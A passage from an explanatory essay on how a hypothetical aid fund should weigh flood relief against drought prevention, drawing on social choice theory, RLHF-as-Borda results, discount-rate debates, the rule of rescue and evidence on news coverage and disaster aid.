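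The second assumption means that the fund's valuation can depend only on the individual valuations. For each individual and for the fund, the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the individual valuations meets both conditions for every possible gamble.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's theorem leaves out fairness. Suppose two villages have equally strong claims to a single pump. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the pump to one of them outright, but under Harsanyi's assumptions the fund must rank the two procedures equally. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, and a cautious person's choices may not measure how well her life goes. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that a fund which ranks gambles inconsistently will make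 choices it cannot justify together, and that the fairness of a coin toss can count as part of the outcome.

The theorem also does not specify the weights. Equal weights mean little until everyone's utilities are on a common scale, and small errors in that scaling can change the decision. Multiplying the distant group's values by 0.9 makes all three options in the example tie at 0.60, and with any smaller multiplier flood relief wins. A manager who overestimates the distant group's gains by a little more than 10 per cent will therefore choose the wrong option by the utilitarian rule's own standard.

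One common remedy is to rescale each person's answers so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. The nearby group's values then become 1, 0.5 and 0, and flood relief wins with 0.60, ahead of the split at 0.50 and the water works at 0.40. But rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, and the fund needs to find out whether they do.

Maximin requires comparing how well off people are rather than how much they would gain. Suppose the distant group is poorer, so all its values should be 0.2 lower. Every option's average falls by 0.08, so the utilitarian choice is still the water works. Maximin now chooses the water works too, because they leave nobody below 0.4, while the split leaves the distant group at 0.3.

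Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that such comparisons between people are value judgements that no observation could confirm. Harsanyi thought people could make these comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. Aid workers already compare needs when they decide that a starving child should eat before a hungry adult. That judgement is easy, though, while the decision in the example depends on a difference of 10 per cent.

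Harsanyi thought that a rational person choosing behind the veil of ignorance would maximise average utility, while Rawls thought that she would protect the worst-off, since she might be among them. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published an early test of how people behind the veil choose principles for an AI system. They ran five studies with 2,508 participants, using a game in which group members harvested trees with help from an AI assistant, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. Participants chose whether the assistant should maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-placed members.

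Participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did, and they were more likely to keep to their choice once they learned their position. They explained their choices in terms of fairness, and their attitudes to risk did not account for the result. This supports Rawls's prediction about what people choose, but not necessarily his claim about what they should choose. The fund is also deciding who lives, while the participants' choices affected only small rewards.

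### How reward learning becomes a Borda count

Developers of language models face the same choice of rule, though they may not see it as one. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to score answers from these comparisons, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. When people disagree, the scores have to reconcile their views somehow. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a proof that, under ideal conditions, the scores rank answers exactly as the Borda rule would. The argument has four steps:

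1. Give each option *a* a reward *r(a)*. The *Bradley-Terry model* predicts that the share of people who prefer *a* to *b* is σ(*r(a)* − *r(b)*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.
2. Let *P(a,b)* be the actual share who prefer *a* to *b*. Training minimises a *loss*, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the loss is −*P(a,b)* log σ(*r(a)* − *r(b)*) − *P(b,a)* log σ(*r(b)* − *r(a)*).
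3. As *r(a)* rises, the loss for that pair changes at the rate σ(*r(a)* − *r(b)*) − *P(a,b)*, the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences average to zero across the alternatives *b*. The average predicted share for *a* therefore equals the average actual share, which is its Borda score.
4. The average predicted share rises with *r(a)*, and the same curve links the two for every option. An option with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

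With three options, the fitted rewards in the worked example are about 0.27 for flood relief, 0 for the split and −0.27 for the water works. The model predicts that 57 per cent prefer flood relief to the split and 63 per cent prefer it to the water works, but the true figure is 60 per cent in both cases. Its predictions are slightly wrong for every comparison but match each option's average, which determines the ranking.

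Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, although critics say that this rewards blandness. Developers can change the rule without meaning to. Many replace the labels on each comparison with the majority's choice before training. According to the survey, this amounts to using the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Under that rule, flood relief would win in the example even with the engineers' extra versions on the list.

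Near-duplicates matter more for language models than for committees, because a model can phrase the same advice in hundreds of ways. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes a test on synthetic data in which adding near-copies changed which topic received the highest reward. It proposes weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that answers with many near-copies count for less. With this weighting, adding near-copies barely changed the rewards in the test. If the three versions of the water works in the fund's case share the weight of one option, flood relief keeps its score of 0.60, the water works score 0.55, and the extra versions no longer change the winner. Someone must still decide which options count as similar, because two wells in different villages may have almost the same project description but serve different people.

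The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, conditions that real reward models don't meet. A real model has to score answers nobody has compared, so it relies on features that answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that such a model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. This can happen when fitting more common or more influential comparisons outweighs fitting the unanimous one. The result doesn't show how often this happens.

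### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which option someone prefers but not how strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much welfare can be lost as a result. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best available option's average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the average welfare that was possible.

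The model lets people choose inconsistently. A person picks option *a* over *b* with probability σ(β × the difference in value), so a large β means people nearly always choose what they value more. This inconsistency is useful because people waver more over small differences than large ones. In the worked example with β = 1, people near the flood choose flood relief over the water works 65 per cent of the time, and people far away do so 27 per cent of the time. Overall, flood relief wins only 49.5 per cent of these comparisons, and the water works get the highest Borda score. With β = 10, nearly everyone votes as in the first table and flood relief wins.

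Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is close to β/2 when β is large. The Borda rule's distortion is at most the square of this bound and, for large β, at least about β. An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a way of answering, randomized if necessary, that no other way would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

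| β | How often people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, which Nash learning achieves | Upper bound for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case involves a small group with a great deal at stake. Let β be 5, and suppose that about 20 per cent of people value one option at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80 per cent value that option at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority almost always choose their option, but the majority choose against it only 62 per cent of the time because their preference is weak. Every comparison therefore splits about 50-50, and no method can identify from the totals which option has the higher average value, even though it averages 0.20 and the others 0.08. Data like these would arise if people in a remote district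 will die without a well and many people elsewhere mildly prefer something else.

Developers usually keep a newly trained language model close to the original one. Under this constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. In the proof, the best option appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the model can hardly ever produce it. The model has to choose between two other options, whose rewards depend mostly on how they compared with the best one. Training can then favour an option that a tiny minority love over one that the majority find tolerable. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under the same constraint.

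These bounds describe the worst case, so a method with a better guarantee may still do worse in a particular case. If everyone in the worked example votes consistently, Nash learning chooses flood relief, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. Flood relief is the worst of the three options by the utilitarian standard, although the loss is small (0.64/0.60, or about 1.07).

The model also implicitly compares people's welfare. Because it puts all values between 0 and 1 and gives everyone the same β, it treats people who answer consistently as caring a lot and people who answer inconsistently as caring little. But people also answer inconsistently when they are tired or find the question confusing, and many of GiveWell's respondents found the questions about risk confusing. Treating their confusion as indifference would give them too little weight.

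Asking each person to make more than one comparison would help show how preferences differ within a population. Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal what types of people there are and how common each type is. A fund that wants to protect the worst-off needs this information because totals from single comparisons will not show who they are.

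### Setting limits on harm

If the managers know what each person wants, they can maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way of calculating the result. It describes each option by a list of features, which for a food delivery might be the recipients' poverty and the distance to them. Each person's preferences are a list of weights, one for each feature. An option's value to that person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

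A model that chooses between many pairs of deliveries will tend to select some features over others. Its *impact vector* ψ measures how much more or less it selects each feature than it would by tossing a coin each time. For a choice *z*, let α_z be the difference in features between the two options and *p_z* the probability that the model picks the first. Then ψ is the average of α_z × (*p_z* − ½) over all the choices.

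Suppose a model's impact is +0.2 on poverty and +0.1 on distance, so it sends food to poorer and more distant places than coin tosses would. A person who weights poverty at 3 and distance at −1 gains 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, while someone who weights them at 1 and −4 loses 0.2. Welfare is *linear* in the impact vector, meaning it is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by a fixed weight. This works because a person's weights are the same in every choice, so one can average the features before applying the weights.

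The set of possible impact vectors, called the *impact space*, is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Finding the best model means finding the point in this space with the highest total welfare, which is a standard linear programming problem. A limit on harm requires a person's welfare to be at least some floor *b*, which excludes the part of the space where the person would do worse. A group can also have a floor, using the weighted sum of its members' preferences in place of one person's. If everyone's floor is 0, nobody does worse than under coin tosses. The highest floor that everyone can have at once gives the maximin result.

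Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that imposing floors has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below them. For example, if the fund's managers can again divide the money in any proportion, but must give people near the flood a value of at least 0.5, the best plan gives one-sixth of the money to flood relief and the rest to the water works. The average falls from 0.640 to 0.633. The managers could reach the same plan by counting each person near the flood as 1.11 people, though at that weight every other division would score equally well. People who reject partiality towards neighbours might still accept a floor, since it protects whichever group would do badly.

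The researchers tested the method on choices about food distribution by 19 stakeholders of 412 Food Rescue, an American charity. Each stakeholder had made 45 choices between possible recipients described by seven features, such as poverty, income and distance. The fitted weights correctly predicted 79.5 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. The stakeholders mostly agreed on which features should count in a recipient's favour but disagreed about how much each should count.

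The aggregation rule made a large difference. Under a *random dictatorship*, the stated preference of one randomly chosen participant determines the decision. Nobody can gain by lying, because a lie only matters if the liar is chosen, and then it works against them. On the food data, this rule lost 31.0 per cent of the welfare that the utilitarian optimum gained over coin tosses. The loss was 15.7 per cent for choices about kidney patients and 41.8 per cent for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, where people disagreed more.

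If a model trained with pooled RLHF chooses between pairs of options according to its fitted probabilities, the result is on average the same as asking a random labeller each time. This is compatible with the Borda result, which concerns how scores rank the options. A system that always takes the highest-scoring option follows the Borda rule, while one that chooses in proportion to its predictions gives each side some of what it wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that when labellers' choices are somewhat random, a participant can gain more influence by exaggerating the strength of their preferences.

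Another dataset, in which 2,387 people compared chatbot answers, illustrates the effect of floors. Without floors, some people did worse than if coin tosses had made the decisions. With floors, nobody fell below the limit, but average welfare dropped as the limit rose, and a small number of people accounted for most of that drop. In all these results, "welfare" means how closely the decisions match the participants' own views. A "harmed" stakeholder in the food data is someone whose opinions the model overrides, and who may not be hungry. To protect recipients with floors, a fund would need data on the recipients' own welfare.

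### A separate model for each community

Another response to disagreement is to stop looking for one rule. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra used impossibility theorems like Arrow's to argue that RLHF cannot align a single model with everyone, and recommended that developers build models for particular groups of users instead. The flooded community would train a model on its own preferences, and the distant region would train another.

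The approach works well when each group can receive something different. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe a case with two equally common types of people and two answers, each of which pleases only one type. Any single policy has an average welfare of one half, but giving each type its own answer raises this to 1. The paper's training method achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning with one policy for everyone.

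A fund cannot give each community its preferred option, because money spent on flood relief is no longer available for water works. Two models, each well aligned with one community, would give the fund conflicting recommendations and leave the managers to resolve the conflict. Halpern and colleagues describe ways of combining several models, such as showing users a range of answers, distilling them into a consensus statement or picking a model at random. A range of answers would show the managers what each community wants, but they would still have to choose. Picking a model at random in proportion to population would give flood relief a 60 per cent chance.

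The managers could also divide the budget first and let each community's model decide how to spend its share. This would suit choices that affect only one place, such as whether households get cash or grain. But the formula for dividing the money is itself an aggregation rule. Dividing it by population would give 60 per cent to the flooded district. The average value would then be 0.616, which is lower than under the even split, and the distant group would be left with 0.4 instead of 0.5.

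## How future harm is weighed against present need

So far, a death averted in ten years has counted the same as a death averted now. Governments commonly count later benefits for less, using a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit loses weight. The rate compounds, so a benefit *t* years away is divided by (1 + *r*)^*t* at a rate *r*. At 3 per cent, the 150 expected deaths averted by the water works count as about 112, still more than the 100 averted by flood relief. At 5 per cent they count as about 92, which is fewer. The two options are equal at about 4.1 per cent, where ten years of discounting divides the benefit by 1.5.

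Discounting can also combine with a preference for neighbours to change a decision. Suppose the managers discount at 3 per cent and give a nearby life a weight of 1.2. Flood relief then scores 120 and the water works 112, although either adjustment alone would have left the water works ahead. An official who saw only an AI system's final ranking would not know that it depended on both.

### Four reasons to count a later benefit for less

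*Pure time preference* means giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. Growing wealth matters because people in the future may be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Uncertainty matters because the benefit may never arrive. Finally, a fund that waits may be able to act later, perhaps with better information or more money.

Economists usually combine pure time preference and growing wealth in a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory in 1928:

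*r* = δ + η*g*

- *r* is the discount rate on money or consumption.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference.
- η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from it. If η is 2, she gets a quarter as much.
- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

The formula follows from comparing an extra dollar now with one in *t* years. The good an extra dollar does for someone who consumes *c* is proportional to *c*^(−η). If consumption grows at a steady rate *g*, it will be e^(*gt*) times as high after *t* years, so the later dollar will do e^(−η*gt*) times as much good. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δ*t*). The product is e^(−(δ + η*g*)*t*), so the discount rate is δ + η*g*.

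Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, warns that the standard version of this model ignores inequality among people alive at the same time. A fund that works in one poor region can therefore go wrong by using average growth. If consumption in the drying region fell by 1 per cent a year, with η at 1.25 and δ at 0.5 per cent, the formula would give a discount rate of −0.75 per cent, so a dollar delivered there later would count for more than a dollar delivered now.

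The wealth effect, η*g*, applies to money but not to health, since saving a woman's life does no less for her if her income has doubled. The Green Book, the British government's guidance on judging public projects, uses a standard rate of 3.5 per cent, which *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) breaks down into 0.5 for pure time preference, 2 for growing wealth and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. For health, the Green Book leaves out the wealth effect and uses 1.5 per cent. The water works would score 106 at the standard rate and 129 at the health rate.

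Freeman and Groom, in advice the Treasury commissioned but need not accept, recommend a standard rate of 3 per cent and no separate rate for health. Officials would convert health benefits into money, let their value rise over time and then discount them at the standard rate. If the value of a life rose by 2 per cent a year, the net discount rate would be about 1 per cent and the water works would score 136. An AI system that applied the 3 per cent rate directly to a count of deaths would leave out the rise in value and give the water works a score of 112.

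The figure of 150 expected deaths already allows for the chance that no drought comes, so an analyst who raised the discount rate to reflect that chance would count it twice. Risks not included in that figure could justify a further reduction. If a war or an earthquake had a 2 per cent chance each year of destroying the water works, the works would have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten years, which would reduce the 150 to 123. This risk works like a discount rate because it recurs every year, whereas the risk that the builders will do a bad job reduces the benefit only once, however long the delay.

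Uncertainty about future wealth usually lowers the discount rate, because a benefit does the most good if people turn out to be poor. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from the rate to account for rare economic disasters. They also recommend a rate of only 1.5 per cent for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which help most when a whole society is in severe decline. Water projects that help most in a drought resemble such insurance on a local scale.

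The managers do not need a discount rate to account for the chance to act later, because they can estimate it directly. Suppose that if this fund does not pay for the water works, another donor will do so in time with probability *q*. Building them now then averts only 150 × (1 − *q*) additional deaths in expectation, and flood relief is the better choice if *q* is more than one-third. This calculation leaves out what the other donor would otherwise have done with the money. Because aid budgets fell in 2025, managers would need good evidence before assuming that someone else will pay.

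### Stern, Nordhaus and the expert surveys

The economist Nicholas Stern argued in his review of climate change for the British government (2007) that the world should cut emissions quickly and deeply. The American economist William Nordhaus objected that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Stern's central rate at 1.4 per cent and Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5 per cent. A million dollars of damage in a hundred years counts as about $249,000 today at the first rate and $12,000 at the second.

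Stern chose the inputs to his discount rate on ethical grounds and saw almost no reason to give later generations' welfare less weight. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match actual returns on investment. He reasoned that if other investments earn more than cutting emissions does, the world could make those investments and leave future people better off. Greaves replies that market returns can show that a better investment exists, but a project that earns less than the best investment may still be better than consuming the money now. Nordhaus's argument also assumes that someone will make the better investment and pass the proceeds on to future people.

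Pure time preference attracted much of the attention in this dispute, but it explains only a quarter of the difference between the rates that Greaves lists. She gives Stern's inputs as δ = 0.1, η = 1 and *g* = 1.3, and Nordhaus's as δ = 1, η = 2 and *g* = 2, which makes Nordhaus's rate 5 per cent rather than 4.5. The other 2.7 of the 3.6 percentage points come from the wealth effect, which doesn't apply to lives, so most of the disagreement is irrelevant to a decision about lives.

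In 2014 Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and they analysed answers from 197. The median recommended discount rate was 2 per cent and the mean 2.3 per cent, and answers ranged from 0 to 10 per cent. Over three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5 per cent and the mean 1.1 per cent.

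Most of these experts did not simply apply the Ramsey formula, which would have given an average rate of 3.5 per cent from their own inputs, over a percentage point above what they recommended. The many who mentioned uncertainty or environmental scarcity tended to choose lower rates. The experts also disagreed about whether choosing a rate was an ethical or a financial question. By the survey's estimate, an expert who relied only on forecast returns would recommend a rate two percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice to future generations.

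Economists have no special authority on ethics, so Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. Of the 29 who replied, only 15 gave any numbers. Their mean discount rate was 2.27 per cent, the same as the economists', and all but one of those who gave a range would accept 2 per cent. Their median rate of pure time preference was zero. Several philosophers and economists who favoured a positive rate of pure time preference cited the risk of human extinction, which is a form of uncertainty rather than a preference for earlier benefits.

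| Source of the rate | Full rate | Score of the water works | Pure time preference only | Score of the water works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4% | 131 | 0.1% | 149 |
| Median economist in Drupp and colleagues | 2% | 123 | 0.5% | 143 |
| Green Book, current | 3.5% | 106 | 0.5% | 143 |
| Nordhaus, as listed by Greaves | 5% | 92 | 1% | 136 |

Only Nordhaus's full rate favours flood relief, and only because of a wealth effect that does not apply to lives. The surveys asked about public projects with effects over more than a hundred years, measured in money and with risk already removed, so they do not directly address deaths ten years away. They also sampled authors published in leading journals, and Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may under-represent people from developing countries. Even so, a manager who chose flood relief purely because later deaths matter less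 would need a rate of pure time preference nearly four times the economists' average.

### Whether time alone should matter

The main argument for a zero rate of pure time preference is impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good in 2036 as in 2026 if everything else about the patient is the same. Greaves adds an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life therefore seems better, but a positive rate can rank it lower.

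If a fund's managers discount the future but not the past, they will regret some of their choices, and they could have predicted this. At a pure time preference of 5 per cent, averting 150 expected deaths in ten years counts the same as averting about 92 today, so they choose flood relief that averts 100 today. Ten years later, they will judge that averting the 150 would have been better, though they have learned nothing new. They could avoid this by applying the same rate to the past, but then a death a century ago would count for far more than a death today.

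On the other side, Kenneth Arrow argued that morality permits people to favour their own generation, much as it permits them to favour their families. He also calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a zero rate would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for their successors. Critics answer that future welfare can be equally valuable even if nobody has a duty to sacrifice everything for it. Arrow's calculation is also a weaker objection here because it describes sacrifices for descendants who will be richer, while the people in the drying region are likely to be poor.

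Another defence, based on democracy, is that governments should be impatient because their people are. But impatience about one's own pleasures is weak evidence about how to treat other people's deaths. Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next has not expressed a view about whether a stranger's child should die in ten years.

### Groups that change their minds

A fund's discount rate may change over time even if each manager's rate is constant. Suppose one manager discounts at 3 per cent and another at 7, and the fund averages the weights they give to each future year. The fund's rate is about 5.0 per cent in the first year but only 3.5 per cent by the fiftieth, because the weights of the manager who discounts at 7 per cent shrink faster and make up less of the average.

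This can make the fund abandon its own plans. Suppose it sets up a reserve that could avert either 100 deaths thirty years from now or 150 deaths forty years from now. Today, the earlier option scores 27.2 and the later one 28.0, so the fund plans for the later one. Thirty years later, managers with the same two rates average their weights again. The earlier option now scores 100 and the later one 94, so the fund switches to the earlier option, although only the date has changed.

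In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved that if people discount at different rates, any method of combining their preferences will be *time-inconsistent* unless it sometimes picks an option that everyone likes less or always follows one person. Adding up utilities produces a *present bias*, a tendency to favour the earlier benefit once it is close. Voting does not solve the problem, because it can produce cycles like those in Arrow's theorem. In their laboratory experiments, three-quarters of the participants who chose on behalf of a group showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent chose consistently. According to *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016), the averaged discounting in large groups approaches a *hyperbolic* curve, which is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones.

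Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, showed that a group can stay consistent if its members' weights change over time. In the example, the patient manager would need about 76 per cent of the say in year thirty. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency from time invariance. *Time consistency* means that a plan which is best today remains best later. *Time invariance* means that the group's preferences depend on how far in the future an outcome is, not on the calendar date. Equal votes at every meeting give the fund time invariance but can make its plans inconsistent.

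Managers could also bind their successors. Once the fund has built the water works, later managers do little damage by changing their minds, but they can easily break a promise to maintain the works for thirty years. An AI system that recalculates its advice each year from its users' averaged preferences could likewise recommend starting the water works and later recommend stopping the payments, even with no fault in its software.

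A single manager who is unsure whether the right discount rate is 3 or 7 per cent faces a similar calculation. Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that she should average the weights the two rates produce, which makes her rate fall the further ahead she looks. HM Treasury uses a falling rate of this kind, with 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3.0 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging the future values of investments instead makes the rate rise. Greaves thinks neither shortcut is right in general and recommends calculating the expected effect on welfare directly. The two averaging methods give 94 and 91 for the fund, so both favour flood relief.

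### Equal treatment over an endless future

If the future has no end, treating all generations equally can conflict with always preferring improvements. Suppose every second generation is well off and the others are badly off, forever. Making one of the badly-off generations well off would help someone and harm no one, so it should count as better. But the original and changed futures both contain endlessly many generations of each kind, so rearranging the generations can turn one future into the other. If their order doesn't matter at all, the two futures must be equally good.

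Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking of endless futures can treat generations equally, always prefer improvements, and be *continuous*. Equal treatment here means only that swapping two generations makes no difference, and continuity roughly means that tiny changes in welfare do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that even without continuity, no numerical score can meet the other two conditions. An AI system that ranked endless futures by score would therefore have to treat some generations unequally or fail to prefer some improvements.

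A ten-year decision avoids the conflict because the number of deaths is finite and can be added up. Some economists have used these theorems to defend a positive rate of pure time preference, but Greaves cites Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small rate would be enough. The theorems therefore don't support a rate anywhere near 4 per cent.

### The case for rescue

Many people would send boats to the flood however much future harm is discounted. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen called this impulse the *rule of rescue* in *Bentham in a Box* (1986). People feel they must save an identifiable person from imminent death, even when the same money could save more people elsewhere. The underlying distinction, between identified and statistical lives, comes from Thomas Schelling's *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). An *identified life* is that of a particular person in danger, such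 as a girl who needs an operation. A *statistical life* is an expected death among people nobody can yet name, such as the extra patients who will die if a hospital's equipment deteriorates.

Psychologists have found that people give more to identified recipients, although perhaps not much more. Deborah Small and George Loewenstein reported in 2003 that people gave more to a recipient whom the experimenters had already selected than to one not yet selected, even though the givers knew nothing else about either. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that identifying a victim had an average effect of only r = 0.05. These experiments measure what influences donors, and those influences may be morally irrelevant.

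A moral argument for rescue can start from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon held that acceptable principles are those nobody could reasonably reject, which requires comparing individual people's objections rather than simply adding them up. Someone who will almost certainly die without help has a stronger objection than any one of many people who each face a small risk.

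Whether comparing claims one by one favours the flooded community depends on whether the rescuers know who would die without help. If 100 people are stranded on roofs, each of them faces near-certain death. But suppose flood relief means medicine and clean water for the whole district, where disease would otherwise kill 100 people whom nobody can yet name. Each living resident of the drying region then has twice as much at stake as a resident of the district, as in the weighted vote. The comparison now favours the water works, even though the flood is happening today.

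Critics of the rule of rescue reply that statistical deaths happen to real people. By the time the drought comes, its victims will be as identifiable as the people on the roofs. Some philosophers in Scanlon's tradition therefore judge an objection by the harm someone eventually suffers rather than by the risk each person faced beforehand. On that view, it makes no difference that nobody can name the drought's victims yet.

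A fund that always chooses rescue may also never get round to prevention. If it faced the same choice every year for a decade, always choosing rescue would avert 1,000 deaths, while always choosing prevention would avert an expected 1,500. People who did not know where they would live would have reason to prefer prevention. A defender of rescue can answer that the person on the roof does know where she is, and that she never agreed to die for a better average. The managers could split the money evenly, but each year that would avert 25 fewer expected deaths than funding the water works alone, and it would still leave half the flood victims without rescue.

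### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

The drought's youngest victims cannot ask the fund for anything, so someone else would have to speak for them. Wales created such a role, the Future Generations Commissioner, through its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of long-term effects and makes recommendations. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto a decision.

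The act's best-known test was a planned motorway around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it against a planning inspector's advice, citing its cost and the damage to the environment. Howe's opposition may have helped, but the government could have cancelled it over the cost alone. In *So, What's Different?* (2020), the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies were applying the act's principles but needed to do so more thoroughly. This finding is evidence about how officials work and does not establish that future people will be better off.

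Such offices are also easy to abolish, and the future people they represent cannot vote to keep them. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and did not renew it after its first term. Hungary elected a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008 and merged the office into that of its general ombudsman in 2012.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a representative for future people can change a group's choice. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues asked groups of three in Japan to choose between more money for themselves and an option that left more for later groups. When one member was assigned to speak for the later groups, 60 per cent of groups chose the more generous option, compared with 28 per cent otherwise. The stakes were small, and the generous option did not require leaving anyone in urgent need without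 help.

A trustee for future people could change the fund's decision, as when votes on behalf of future children broke the tie between two equally weighted groups. But the managers would have to decide which future people the trustee represents. An official appointed by the fund's home country would mostly represent that country's future residents, including the flooded community's grandchildren, so the drying region's children would need their own trustee.

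## Why slow-onset crises are funded late, and what forecasts change

In the worked example, the fund's managers know the odds of a drought and already have the money. Real donors seldom have either advantage. They have to find money for a crisis that is still building while others are already on the news, and they may get little credit if the money prevents the crisis. A better forecast can help if a donor has agreed in advance to pay when the forecast reaches a certain level, though it does not remove these pressures.

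### News coverage and American relief

The worst disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so a link between the two does not prove that coverage brings aid. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, avoided this problem by looking for events that fill the news but are unrelated to need. They studied 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. For each one, they checked whether it coincided with the Olympic Games and measured *news pressure*, the number of minutes that American evening bulletins gave to their top three stories over the following 40 days.

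A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the evening news and 6 points less likely to receive help from the US government's foreign disaster office. These differences are large, given that the networks covered only about a tenth of all disasters and the office helped with about a fifth. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

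News coverage matters most in borderline cases. A catastrophe on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake will get aid with or without it. Coverage raised the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points for the average disaster, but by an estimated 70 points or so, with a wide margin of error, for disasters that made the news only because little else was happening.

Slow crises rarely get that coverage. The networks reported around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but under 5 per cent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. After adjusting for the number of people killed and affected, the country and the date, Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that a food shortage would have to kill about 39,000 people to get as much coverage as an eruption that kills one. That ratio comes from extending a statistical curve a long way, so it is evidence of a large gap but not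 a precise measure of it.

The American disaster office helped in 30 per cent of droughts, compared with 19 per cent of all disasters. But the average drought in the data killed about 18,700 people and the average disaster 590, so one would expect droughts to receive help more often. The study also records whether relief came but not when, so it only indirectly supports the idea that slow crises get money late. Networks usually ran their first story within days of a disaster, and a drought doesn't begin on a single day.

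Officials in other donor countries describe similar pressures. City, University of London's *16 country study shows how news shapes governments humanitarian aid* (2021) describes interviews by Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright with 30 senior policymakers. The researchers found that intense national coverage leads the public, charities and elected politicians to press for more money, whether or not the crisis merits it. The effect seemed limited to emergency budgets, which are relatively small. Officials may misjudge what influences them, but their accounts suggest how news coverage leads to a grant, which Eisensee and Strömberg could not establish.

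Governments of affected countries can add to the delay. Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, argues that leaders who ask for help with a drought reveal to powerful donors that they failed to prepare for it. A leader who wants to appear competent therefore has a reason to wait. Waiting can delay even a willing donor, since the American disaster office required, among other conditions, that representatives of the affected population want its help.

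### What voters reward

Politicians may also expect more votes for relief than for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It looks at changes within each county, so lasting differences between counties cannot explain the results, and it also allows for national swings.

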